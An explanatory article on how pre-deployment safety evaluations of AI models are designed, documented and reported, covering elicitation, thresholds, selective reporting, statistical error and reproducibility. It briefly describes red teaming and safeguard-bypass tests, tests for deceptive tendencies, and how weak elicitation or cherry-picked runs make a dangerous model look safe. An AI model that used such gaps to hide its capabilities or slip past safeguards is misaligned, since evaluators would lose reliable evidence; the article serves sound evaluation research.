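# Standardization and documentation of pre-deployment safety evaluations

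## What is a pre-deployment safety evaluation, and what would it mean to standardise one?

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside party runs on an AI model before its release, to judge how much harm the model could do. Some tests measure a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computers. Others look for harmful tendencies, such as deceiving users, or check whether safeguards hold against attempts to bypass them. Most of the models tested are large language models, which produce text and, once connected to other software, can write programs, search the web and work on a task for hours. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the other companies that build them cite the results as grounds for release.

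Testers run pre-deployment safety evaluations in very different ways. One team may follow a script written months earlier that fixes the questions, settings and pass mark. Another may type whatever seems worth trying and stop when it has seen enough. Their published conclusions can look the same. People who want to standardise evaluations want to address this, but they mean different things by "standardise".

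### One test, from threat to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 contains a case with enough detail to follow from start to finish. (A system card, or model report, is a developer's published account of a model and its safety tests.)

A safety evaluation starts with identifying a threat, which developers usually do together with specialists in the relevant field. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this threat modelling. Anthropic, for example, worries about AI systems that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself, because sudden progress in these fields could upset the balance of power between states.

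Next the developer needs a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk at which some decision or safeguard is required. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automated research.

Nobody can directly observe whether an unreleased model could replace a research department, so Anthropic used proxy tasks. In one of them, the model receives code for training a language model and must make it run four times as fast, which Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of human effort. Anthropic called these tasks "rule-out" evaluations. A model that could replace a research staff could surely do a day's engineering, so a model that fails the task is below the threshold. Passing does not show that a model has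 reached the threshold, since many people who can speed up a program could not run a laboratory.

A model's failure on a test is meaningful only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, settings or extra training. The right amount depends on the threat, and the Frontier Model Forum advises matching what a realistic adversary would achieve with the resources at hand. Much of the work goes into the harness, the software that feeds the model prompts, gives it tools and memory, and controls when it can try again. Another test in the Opus 5 report illustrates how a harness can affect results. ExploitBench divides an attack on a piece of software into 16 stages and counts how many the model completes. Anthropic ran it once with a single attempt, and once with a harness that sent a keep-trying message whenever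 the model gave up early. The average rose from 9.62 stages to 10.14. The model and the problems were the same both times, though the gap is small and some of it may be chance.

Evaluators then score the output. A clock is enough for the speed-up task, but open-ended answers need a grader with a marking scheme, and the grader is often another language model.

Opus 5 made the training code run 68.54 times faster, well above the pass mark of four. Two earlier Anthropic models had reached 50.67 and 69.61. On a harder version, which starts from code that is already well optimised, Opus 5 scored 14.19. Because recent models passed nearly every task in the set, Anthropic concluded that the set no longer provided evidence that a model falls short of the threshold. It still reported the scores for comparison.

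The company still judged that Opus 5 does not cross the threshold. It gave most weight to the experience of its own staff, who had used the model extensively in their daily work and to whom it did not seem close to replacing them. It also cited a capability index built from many benchmarks, and internal measures of research speed that it publishes only in part, for competitive reasons. The company was therefore no longer relying on evidence with a fixed task and a numerical pass mark, and the staff experience it relied on most had neither. This does not prove the judgement wrong, but it gives outsiders much less to check it against.

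The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways of using test results to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. A developer can compare the new model with an older one that it considers safe enough. It can test for a bottleneck skill, one that experts think an attacker would need and usually lacks. Or it can simulate a large part of the harmful scenario, with volunteers in the attacker's role, and see how far they get with and without the model.

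Anthropic relied heavily on comparison when it assessed biological weapons risk. Its policy has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones. Its reports state results against these thresholds. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, met the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but Anthropic still rated it the weaker model. As an example of its reasons, it described a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two tries at different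 effort settings, and produced 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. Three runs are very few, but Anthropic thought them worth reporting because they resemble real research more closely than the short, well-defined tasks do.

### Kinds of test

The main kinds, adapted from the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the taxonomy of these evaluations, are easiest to grasp from harmless examples.

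- An automated benchmark is a set of questions or problems that software can score, such as 500 school physics questions with known answers.
- An agent task gives the model tools and a goal and leaves it to choose its own steps. Finding the cheapest train journey on a mock ticket site would be one, and so is the code speed-up task.
- In red teaming, testers play the adversary and try to make the model misbehave. They might try to coax a chatbot into revealing a secret word that it has instructions to keep.
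- A human uplift study measures what the model adds to a person's abilities. Researchers split volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other only a search engine, and compare how many in each manage to repair a bicycle gear.
- A safeguard test checks the protections around a model. A tester could forbid a cooking assistant to discuss desserts, send it several hundred requests, some of them disguised, and count the dessert recipes that get through.

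These categories overlap because some describe a method and others a purpose. A tester can run the same benchmark with the safeguards off, to find the upper limit of what the model can do, and again with them on, to see what an ordinary user could get out of it. Software can run a benchmark quickly, whereas red teaming and uplift studies take experts, volunteers and time but can probe complicated situations that a question set misses. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests on biological risk, with no expert red teaming or uplift trial, reasoning that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5.

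### Four meanings of "standardised"

The word "standardised" can refer to four properties of a test, and a test can have any one of them without the others. Testers can write the test down so that others can read what they did, fix it before seeing the result so that the outcome cannot influence the rules, and apply it in the same way to every model. Organisations can also share a test, so that a score from one company means the same as a score from another.

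An evaluation can be written down, fixed in advance, applied in the same way to every model, or built on material that many organisations use, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, a tester with ten logic puzzles might improvise for an afternoon and then record every prompt she typed. Her test is now written down, but she settled nothing beforehand, she will do something different with the next model, and nobody else uses it. If she and a colleague instead agree aloud beforehand that seven correct answers will count as a pass, and keep to it, they have fixed the test in advance without writing it down, and they may agree on five for another model next month. She might also run three models, look at all the answers, and only then invent a marking rule, which she applies equally to all three and never records. She has treated the models the same, but she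 could have chosen the rule to favour one of them. Finally, a dozen companies might adopt the puzzles, but if each chooses its own instructions and number of attempts, varies both from model to model, and keeps no notes, the companies share little more than the puzzles.

Actual practice is less extreme but has the same gaps. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers may run and score the same benchmarks inconsistently, which makes their results harder to compare. Anthropic ran ExploitBench, a shared test, with its creators' harness, but raised the time limit for each attempt from 5 hours to 12 because the model's settings made it think for longer. Anthropic disclosed the change, so readers can allow for it.

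Fixing a test in advance also causes problems when the tester later finds a better way to measure the results. One of Anthropic's biology tests asks a model to analyse and design RNA sequences, and 57 human specialists have also taken it. Anthropic at first reported two measures from the test, then found that two others were better at telling its recent models apart. It added the new measures but kept the pass marks on the old ones. This seems a sensible compromise, because the company could use what it had learned without changing the pass marks after seeing the scores.

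"Applied alike" can also mean different things for marking and prompting. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union), recommends that marking always be the same, because otherwise the tester would be comparing graders instead of models, but that prompting depend on the purpose of the test. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the second model's low score would then reveal little about what it could do with a better prompt. Testers can therefore claim to treat models equally either by giving each the same prompt or by spending the same effort on finding the best prompt for each. Equal effort matters more for a rule-out claim, since an adversary will not stick to the standard prompt.

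That guidance covers automated, mostly question-based tests of capability, so the shared rules are most developed for the tests that are easiest to write down. It omits red teaming, uplift studies and tests of a model's tendencies, and leaves agent tasks largely to other documents.

### Plan, log and report

Three documents can record a test, and they answer different questions.

Testers write the plan before the evaluation. In its fullest form, the plan is a written evaluation protocol that specifies which items to use, how to phrase the prompts, which tools and how much computing time to allow, and how to score and analyse the answers. Depositing a time-stamped plan before any results exist is called pre-registration. The International Network describes a demanding version in which testers draft and approve the experiments, and even the report of results, before they start working with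 the model.

Testers keep a log during the test. The International Network recommends retaining all inputs and outputs for both the model and the grader, along with the exact versions of the model and the test code. It also recommends labelling each run as a trial, part of the tuning or the final test. Without these labels, nobody can tell later whether a published score came from the one planned run or was the best of twenty runs.

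The report comes after the evaluation and is normally the only document the public sees. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, system cards can give little detail about how developers reached their results.

The plan, the log and the report cannot replace one another. A plan alone shows only what the tester meant to do. Without a plan, even a complete log may not show whether the tester chose the pass mark after seeing the scores. A reader can compare the plan with the log to find where the tester departed from the intended procedure, and the log with the report to find what the tester left unpublished. Ad hoc testing has no detailed plan, because the tester decides the steps along the way, but it can still have an excellent log.

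### Who tests, and what they stand to gain

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a similar situation at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer can release a model sooner and with fewer restrictions if the result is below the threshold. But it also has reasons to look for dangers, since one that its testers miss can become a public incident, and its engineers can fix only the flaws that someone finds.

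Outside evaluators work by agreement with the developer and depend on it for access and time. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has disclosed that its free computing and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, NPR reported. It says it takes no other payment from them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had an agreement for five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but got four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The consulting firm Accenture evaluates Anthropic from within, while another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products. An evaluator may also benefit from an alarming result, which brings attention and perhaps grants.

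OpenAI's newest arrangement has similar tensions. In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and unfinished versions of models among the material the assessors may see. They may publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential material, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and some researchers complained that the access is much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

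The last group of evaluators is government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Opus 5's hacking skills on simulated networks. An institute earns nothing from a release, but its government may want a thriving AI industry. The International Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now cites building trust and supporting "confident adoption" as reasons for its work.

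All of these testers have some reason to prefer one result to another, and several recent proposals would address this with fixed procedures. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes reproducibility as "optional, fragmented, and unstandardised" even where safety claims justify a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for audits against predefined criteria but notes that no generally accepted criteria exist. The Frontier Model Forum holds that real assessments often need more flexibility, and Anthropic's judgement on Opus 5 rested mainly on something that no benchmark measured. The question is whether a result should count as evidence only if the evaluation followed a written procedure, fixed in advance and applied consistently, and how much testing is worth without one.

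## Why does it matter how a test was chosen?

Suppose a developer reports that its new model correctly answered 44 of 100 questions about a dangerous skill, and that any score below 50 counts as ruling the skill out. To judge this claim, a reader needs to know how a model with the skill would have scored if it had been tested and reported on in the same way. If it would nearly always have scored 50 or more, the 44 is reassuring. But if the developer would have found a way to report a score below 50 whatever the model could do, the 44 is no evidence that the skill is absent, even if every answer behind it is genuine.

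The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence on this idea. Mayo (2022), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, starts from the minimal requirement that nobody has evidence for a claim if their method was practically guaranteed to agree with it and had little or no ability to find its flaws. She calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, used the subtitle of a talk to say that a conjecture passes a severe test only if "a refutation would probably have occurred if ...". An earlier version fits rule-out claims especially well. Mayo (2004) wrote that a test indicates the absence of an error if it did not detect the error but very probably would have if the error were present. In a safety evaluation, the "error" is a dangerous capability.

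How severely a claim has been tested is different from how probable it is. A ten-year-old chatbot almost certainly cannot plan a cyberattack, but asking it one garbled question hardly tests that claim and adds no support for it.

In one of Mayo's examples, researchers at Duke University built a statistical model to predict which chemotherapy would suit which patient, and more than 100 people signed up for trials based on it. The usual check is to hold back some of the data and see how well the model predicts it. A student reported that the developers had removed over half of the samples, keeping only those that fitted best. Two researchers at another cancer centre, Baggerly and Coombes, repeated the work with the held-back data kept properly apart, and the predictions were no better than chance. One of the Duke researchers dismissed this result because they had not used his method, but his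 method could hardly have revealed that the model did not work.

### Ten runs, one report

The effect of choosing a result can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose a test has 100 items, and the developer clears a model, treating the capability as ruled out, if it answers fewer than 50 correctly. A dangerous model answers each item correctly with probability 0.55 and a safe one with probability 0.40. Their average scores are 55 and 40, but luck typically moves a score by about five points either way. One planned run clears the safe model 97% of the time and the dangerous model about 13.5% of the time.

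Suppose the developer now tests five variants of the dangerous model, equal in ability and differing only by luck, and reports the lowest score. The chance that at least one variant scores below 50, giving the developer a passing score to publish, is $1 - 0.8654^5$, or about 51%. With ten variants, the chance rises to 76%.

| Runs behind the one reported | Clears a dangerous model | Clears a safe model | Likelihood ratio for "safe" | Probability of "safe", starting from 50% |
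|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 97% | 7.2 | 88% |
| 5 | 51% | over 99.9% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 10 | 76% | over 99.9% | 1.3 | 57% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. By Bayes's theorem, a reader should multiply their odds that the model is safe by this ratio. A reader who starts undecided should be fairly confident that the model is safe if one planned run clears it, but only barely more confident than at the start if the lowest of ten runs does. In Mayo's terms, the planned run would have caught a dangerous model 87% of the time, and the lowest of ten only 24% of the time. The chance of clearing a dangerous model is the same 76% if the developer stops at the first run that clears it, or after the tenth if none does.

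These figures assume that the developer reports only that the score was below 50, but readers would learn more from the exact score. A dangerous model scores 40 or less in about 0.2% of single runs, so a score of 40 is strong evidence of safety. A score of 49 also passes, but a dangerous model is about 2.5 times as likely as a safe one to get it.

Real variants are rarely independent. They share most of their training, so they tend to get the same questions right, and a low score by luck is less likely among ten of them than among ten unrelated models. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of ten scores clears the dangerous model about half the time. If the variants answer every item identically, the figure returns to 13%. Similarity between variants therefore reduces the problem, but a reader can't tell by how much without knowing how many variants there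 were and how similar they were.

Publishing all ten scores restores the evidence, because a dangerous model will usually have one or two scores below 50 and a safe model nine or ten. If only one of the ten scores were below 50, the results would favour "dangerous" by trillions to one if the runs were independent, and still by several hundred to one at a correlation of 0.5. The meaning of a score also depends on how it was chosen. A 47 from one planned run is close to neutral, favouring "safe" by 1.3 to 1. If readers know that the 47 was the lowest of ten independent runs, it is strong evidence that the model is dangerous, because the other nine must all have scored 47 or more, which would happen with a safe model less than once in a billion attempts.

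A developer that has picked a variant can also test it once more on fresh items and report the score whatever it is. That run clears a dangerous model 13% of the time, regardless of how the developer chose the variant. A longer test also helps. With 1,000 items and the same cut-off at half, one run clears a dangerous model less than 0.1% of the time, rising to about 0.7% if the developer reports the lowest of ten scores. But a longer test only reduces the effect of chance, so it doesn't correct for real differences between test setups.

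### Low scores as good news

A company selling a model wants high scores, and it can raise them by selecting which results to report. In the example, the model that truly answers 40% of items correctly scores 50 or more in 2.7% of single runs, but in 24% of cases if the company reports the best of ten. People who read AI announcements are used to discounting high scores. With a rule-out claim they have to make the opposite correction, because a low score now benefits the company. The same company may want a high score on programming for its customers and a low one on hacking for its safety report.

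A tester can get a low score from a single run by eliciting the model's capabilities poorly. Suppose a clumsy prompt reduces the dangerous model's success rate from 0.55 to 0.45 and leaves the safe model's unchanged. The dangerous model now passes a single run 82% of the time, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2. This weakens the evidence more than picking the lowest of ten careful runs does. The evidence would be just as weak if the tester had written the clumsy prompt into a plan months earlier. Mayo makes the general point that stating a hypothesis in advance does not prevent bias.

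Readers often cannot detect selective testing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, that model reports may not make clear whether a low score reflects a limited model or limited elicitation. They also describe a simpler form of selection, in which a developer publishes only results obtained with the safeguards switched on. This makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody bypassed them.

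### One analysis can be too many

Selection can happen in good faith, even when a researcher runs only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) suggest that researchers often look at the data and run one reasonable analysis, but would have run a different, equally reasonable one had the data come out differently. They regret having helped popularise the word "fishing" for how researchers find publishable results, because it suggests trying one comparison after another until something works, and they doubt that most researchers do this. When critics raise the problem, the researcher can truthfully answer that there was only one analysis, but Gelman and Loken argue that the chance of a false finding depends on all the analyses the researcher could have run.

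One of their examples is a study claiming that men's upper-body strength affects their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers measured arm circumference, mostly in students. In the American sample, the result they were looking for was not statistically significant when they used the survey scale from their Danish sample. It became significant after they removed two questions that they had found unreliable for Americans. In Argentina they used a subscale of two questions. Gelman and Loken grant that these decisions may make perfect sense, but object that they depended on the data, so the reported significance levels no longer mean what they appear to mean.

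A safety tester could easily do the same. Suppose a model scores 52, when it needs a score below 50 to be cleared. The team reads the answers, notices that a few questions were ambiguous, and removes some that the model got right, which brings the score below 50. The questions may really have been ambiguous, but nobody would have looked for them if the model had scored 46. If every score from 50 to 53 gets this review and ends up below 50, the test clears a dangerous model 38% of the time instead of 13%, and the likelihood ratio drops from 7.2 to 2.6. Reviewing the questions in the same way whatever the score would remove this bias. Anthropic avoided a similar choice by keeping the pass marks of its RNA test on the old measures.

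Whole tests can also go unpublished. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the file drawer problem. At the extreme, he wrote, journals could be full of the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95%, which found nothing, sat in researchers' file drawers. The literature as a whole could then be wrong even if every published study was done properly.

*PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sees the same incentives in AI developers as in drug companies, whose wish for positive results led them to bury or play down evidence of side effects. It found very little in recent system cards from some of the largest developers about why they had chosen the published tests, or whether they had run others and left them out. A reader therefore cannot tell whether ten reassuring results came from ten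 tests or from thirty.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-documented AI case of choosing among private runs comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking on which companies aimed for a high score. Visitors to the website type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used records of about two million of these contests and found that the operator let some companies test several unreleased variants and publish a score only for the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

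The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the company with 27 variants later listed one model publicly on the leaderboard, where it ranked second. That model differed from the one Meta released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the listed model to appeal to human voters.

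Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's unpublished variants, so they tried the tactic themselves. (Most of them work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.) They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the benefit of choosing the best of many variants, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten variants in a summary and about 50 points for twenty in the main text.

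The operator disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the researchers had conflated choosing a better variant, which the operator considers part of a benchmark's job, with choosing a lucky one.

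The two sides disagree more about how much luck raises the top score than about how it does so. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level. That is well below the larger simulated figures but above LMArena's 11. It would also be enough to change rankings, since a 17-point gap put the two identical copies four places apart.

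The operator's distinction between better and luckier variants also applies to safety. A developer might train ten models that really differ in how dangerous they are and have good reason to release the one with the lowest danger score, even if luck made that score slightly lower. But if the ten scores come from prompting one model in ten ways, the developer releases the same model whichever score it reports, and an attacker can use whichever prompt draws out the most dangerous behavior.

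LMArena, now called Arena, relies on new votes to correct for luck. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several variants in private and withdraw them. If Arena tested a model before its release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, with every score published permanently and a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. A pre-deployment safety evaluation has no obvious equivalent of the new votes. The developer uses the result to decide whether to release the model, so later evidence can't inform that decision.

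This evidence does not prove that developers choose among safety results in the same way. McCaslin and colleagues cite the leaderboard findings and say only that similar concerns might arise for safety in the future. But if developers do not disclose which tests they left out of their system cards, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

### Does it matter what the tester would have done?

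A respectable school of thought holds that most of this worry is misplaced. In Bayesian statistics, data change beliefs through likelihoods, the probabilities that each hypothesis assigns to the observed data. The formula does not include what the researcher would have done with other data. Mayo quotes a 1963 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Savage, which concluded that the rule for when to stop collecting data is irrelevant to interpreting them. They knew that other statisticians would find this hard to accept. A researcher who checks for a "significant" result at the 5% level as the data come in, and stops on finding one, has a 32% chance of a false finding within 50 observations. Edwards and his co-authors noted that such a researcher is certain to get a significant result eventually.

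The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, whom Mayo also quotes, applied the same reasoning to the timing of a hypothesis. He held that it makes no difference whether somebody formulated a theory in advance or got the idea from the observations. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence counts for more if a theory predicted it than if somebody built the theory to fit it, and they call this the dispute over prediction and accommodation.

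The statistician Richard Royall, who analysed evidence through likelihood ratios alone, accepted a consequence that many people find absurd. If the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of diamonds, the draw favours a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds over a normal deck by 52 to 1, because the trick deck was certain to produce that card and the normal deck had a 1 in 52 chance. Whatever the card, a matching trick-deck theory would have been favoured just as strongly. Royall replied that evidence is different from belief, and that anyone who thought trick decks very rare before the draw should still doubt that this is one. Mayo objects that this relies on the reader's prior opinions to catch bad inferences, and those opinions are open to bias. After-the-fact explanations are often very convincing, especially to the people who come up with them.

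In safety evaluation, accommodation could mean deciding after seeing the results which part of a test matters. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a dangerous model succeeds at each with probability 0.9. A developer that names the crucial step in advance has a 10% chance of seeing the model fail it. One that waits for the results has a 65% chance of finding at least one failed step, and can then argue that this step was the bottleneck. As a Bayesian could reasonably point out, a step's difficulty does not depend on when anyone wrote it down, and failure at a truly indispensable step counts either way. But the developer's claim that the step is indispensable is weaker evidence when made after the results are known, so independent experts would have to confirm it, preferably without knowing which step the model failed.

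The Bayesian position works well when the whole record is available. Suppose a developer tests a model until a run clears it, which happens on the third attempt. A Bayesian who sees all three results will calculate odds of about 140 to 1 that the model is dangerous, without needing to know the stopping rule. Mayo would also distrust the passing result, because testing until a run passes often clears dangerous models.

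Edwards and his co-authors were writing about the full sequence of data, which a reader doesn't have when the developer publishes only the third run. The reader sees only a report, and the probability of seeing that report depends on how the developer chooses what to publish. The tester's habits, which the Bayesian hoped to ignore, therefore affect the likelihood. In the 100-item example, a reader who suspects with 20% probability that a reported clearing score was the lowest of ten should use a likelihood ratio of 3.8 instead of 7.2. At 50% suspicion, the ratio is 2.2. Readers have reason to discount the result even of a developer that ran one planned test, unless it can show that it did so, for instance through pre-registration.

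Gelman's opinions moved in a similar direction. In 2012 he co-wrote *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. In a 2014 post, *In one of life's horrible ironies*, he remarked on how much time he spent worrying about them. He and Loken still think the problem would be small where real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise, and the 1,000-item version of the test shows why.

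Aba Szollosi and colleagues made a different objection in their 2020 article *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* An earlier draft had called pre-registration "redundant, at best". They argued that a statistical test is informative only to the extent that its statistical model matches the theory being tested. Fixing the analysis in advance does not improve a poor match, and it gives researchers little help in thinking of better theories. The example of the clumsy prompt supports their argument, since planning the test more carefully in advance would not have made it informative.

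Their argument works best in a field with strong theories, where a reader can check whether a prediction follows from the theory. No theory determines how many of 100 questions a model must answer before it could help with an attack. The developer has to judge where to set the cut-off, and a reader who does not know when it was set cannot easily tell whether it is sensible or was chosen to suit the results. Even with a good theory, a reader would need a complete log to learn of unpublished runs.

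## How much do results depend on procedure, and can they be reproduced?

In autumn 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta lets anyone download, on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. They got different scores, although all three teams asked the model to reason step by step and showed it eight worked examples first. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

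The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted the final answer differently. After they aligned both, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for the United Kingdom.

None of the teams stood to gain from a low score or picked the lowest of several runs. But six points can easily be the difference between a model passing and failing. Even an honest tester who reports everything has to choose the items, number of attempts, prompt wording, harness, computing budget and marking rules, and each choice can change the score.

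### Items and repeated runs

Even with a fixed setup, a score is uncertain for two reasons. A different set of equally suitable items might have been easier or harder, and the model might solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to separate these effects. If a test has $n$ items and the model attempts each one $m$ times, the standard error (SE), which is the typical gap between the measured score and the true one, is given by

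$$SE^2 = \frac{\text{between-item variance}}{n} + \frac{\text{within-item variance}}{n \times m}$$

Between-item variance is high if the model almost always solves some items and almost never solves others, while within-item variance is high if it solves a typical item about half the time.

A model that scores about 50% on a 100-item test might plausibly have a between-item variance of 0.15 and a within-item variance of 0.10. With one run per item, the standard error would be 5.0 points. Five runs per item, or 500 attempts, would reduce it only to about 4.1, and unlimited runs only to 3.9, because the items stay the same. Using the 500 attempts on 500 different items would reduce it to 2.2.

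Whether the choice of items should count as a source of error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular items in a test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all items of that kind. A claim about benchmark accuracy concerns only the items in the test, so the between-item term drops out of the formula.

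| Test | SE for benchmark accuracy | SE for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 run each | 3.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 items, 5 runs each | 1.4 points | 4.1 points |
| 500 items, 1 run each | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |

A developer that ran 100 items five times could thus report a standard error of 1.4 or 4.1 points from the same data, and both figures would be correct. A rule-out claim needs the larger one, because attackers aren't limited to the benchmark's questions. The choice can also affect comparisons between models. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

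Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, which jointly estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It gives narrower margins of error but relies on more assumptions. When they applied it to 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. This is a concern for anyone who sets a pass mark by asking experts which tasks are hard, though NIST points out that the writers' labels may not be accurate even for humans.

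The larger margin can still be too small, because the formula treats the items as independent. Many tests have groups of related items, which a model tends to get right or wrong together. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error for an Anthropic model was three times as large as under the simple calculation.

METR's best-known measurement has a similar problem. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half of the time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the estimate relies on about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, with typically eight attempts at each task. The number of relevant tasks can be much smaller. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong,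 points out that the best models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. With the variances assumed above and eight attempts per task, a success rate over 14 tasks has an SE of nearly 11 points. METR's estimate is somewhat less fragile than that because it also draws on shorter and longer tasks. But one of the method's main authors says in a note published by METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise it is.

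Researchers have measured how much scores vary between repeated runs more often than how much they depend on the choice of items, because repeating runs takes only time and money. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, using three models and two harnesses. The score for the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. They warn that many reported improvements of two or three points may be noise, since most papers run each task only once.

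An overall score can also stay steady while results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five repeats of a coding test with the same model and settings. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. But of the 32 test cases, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only sometimes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that if an agent scores 70% because it always fails the same tasks, its users can find those tasks and work around them, but they can't if it fails different tasks each time.

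With dangerous capabilities, an occasional success may be enough to cause harm. A model that completes an attack in 20% of attempts would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time, so a score of 20% may be much less reassuring than it looks, especially if the attacker can practise on a copy of the target. Repeated attempts help the attacker less if the first failure sets off an alarm. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do, alongside the average.

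Government testers found this kind of inconsistency too. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the International Network's third joint exercise. In the cybersecurity part, institutes ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode, with 79 tasks, and Cybench, with 40 harder ones. They made ten attempts at each task and varied one setting at a time. One model had mixed results on 49% of the Intercode tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model had mixed results on 57%. The uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, as the formula would suggest.

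*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) scores the safety of chat models from 0 to 100. The typical distance between a model's score and its ten-run average fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. Some of this drop is automatic, because the nine runs were among the ten that made up the average.

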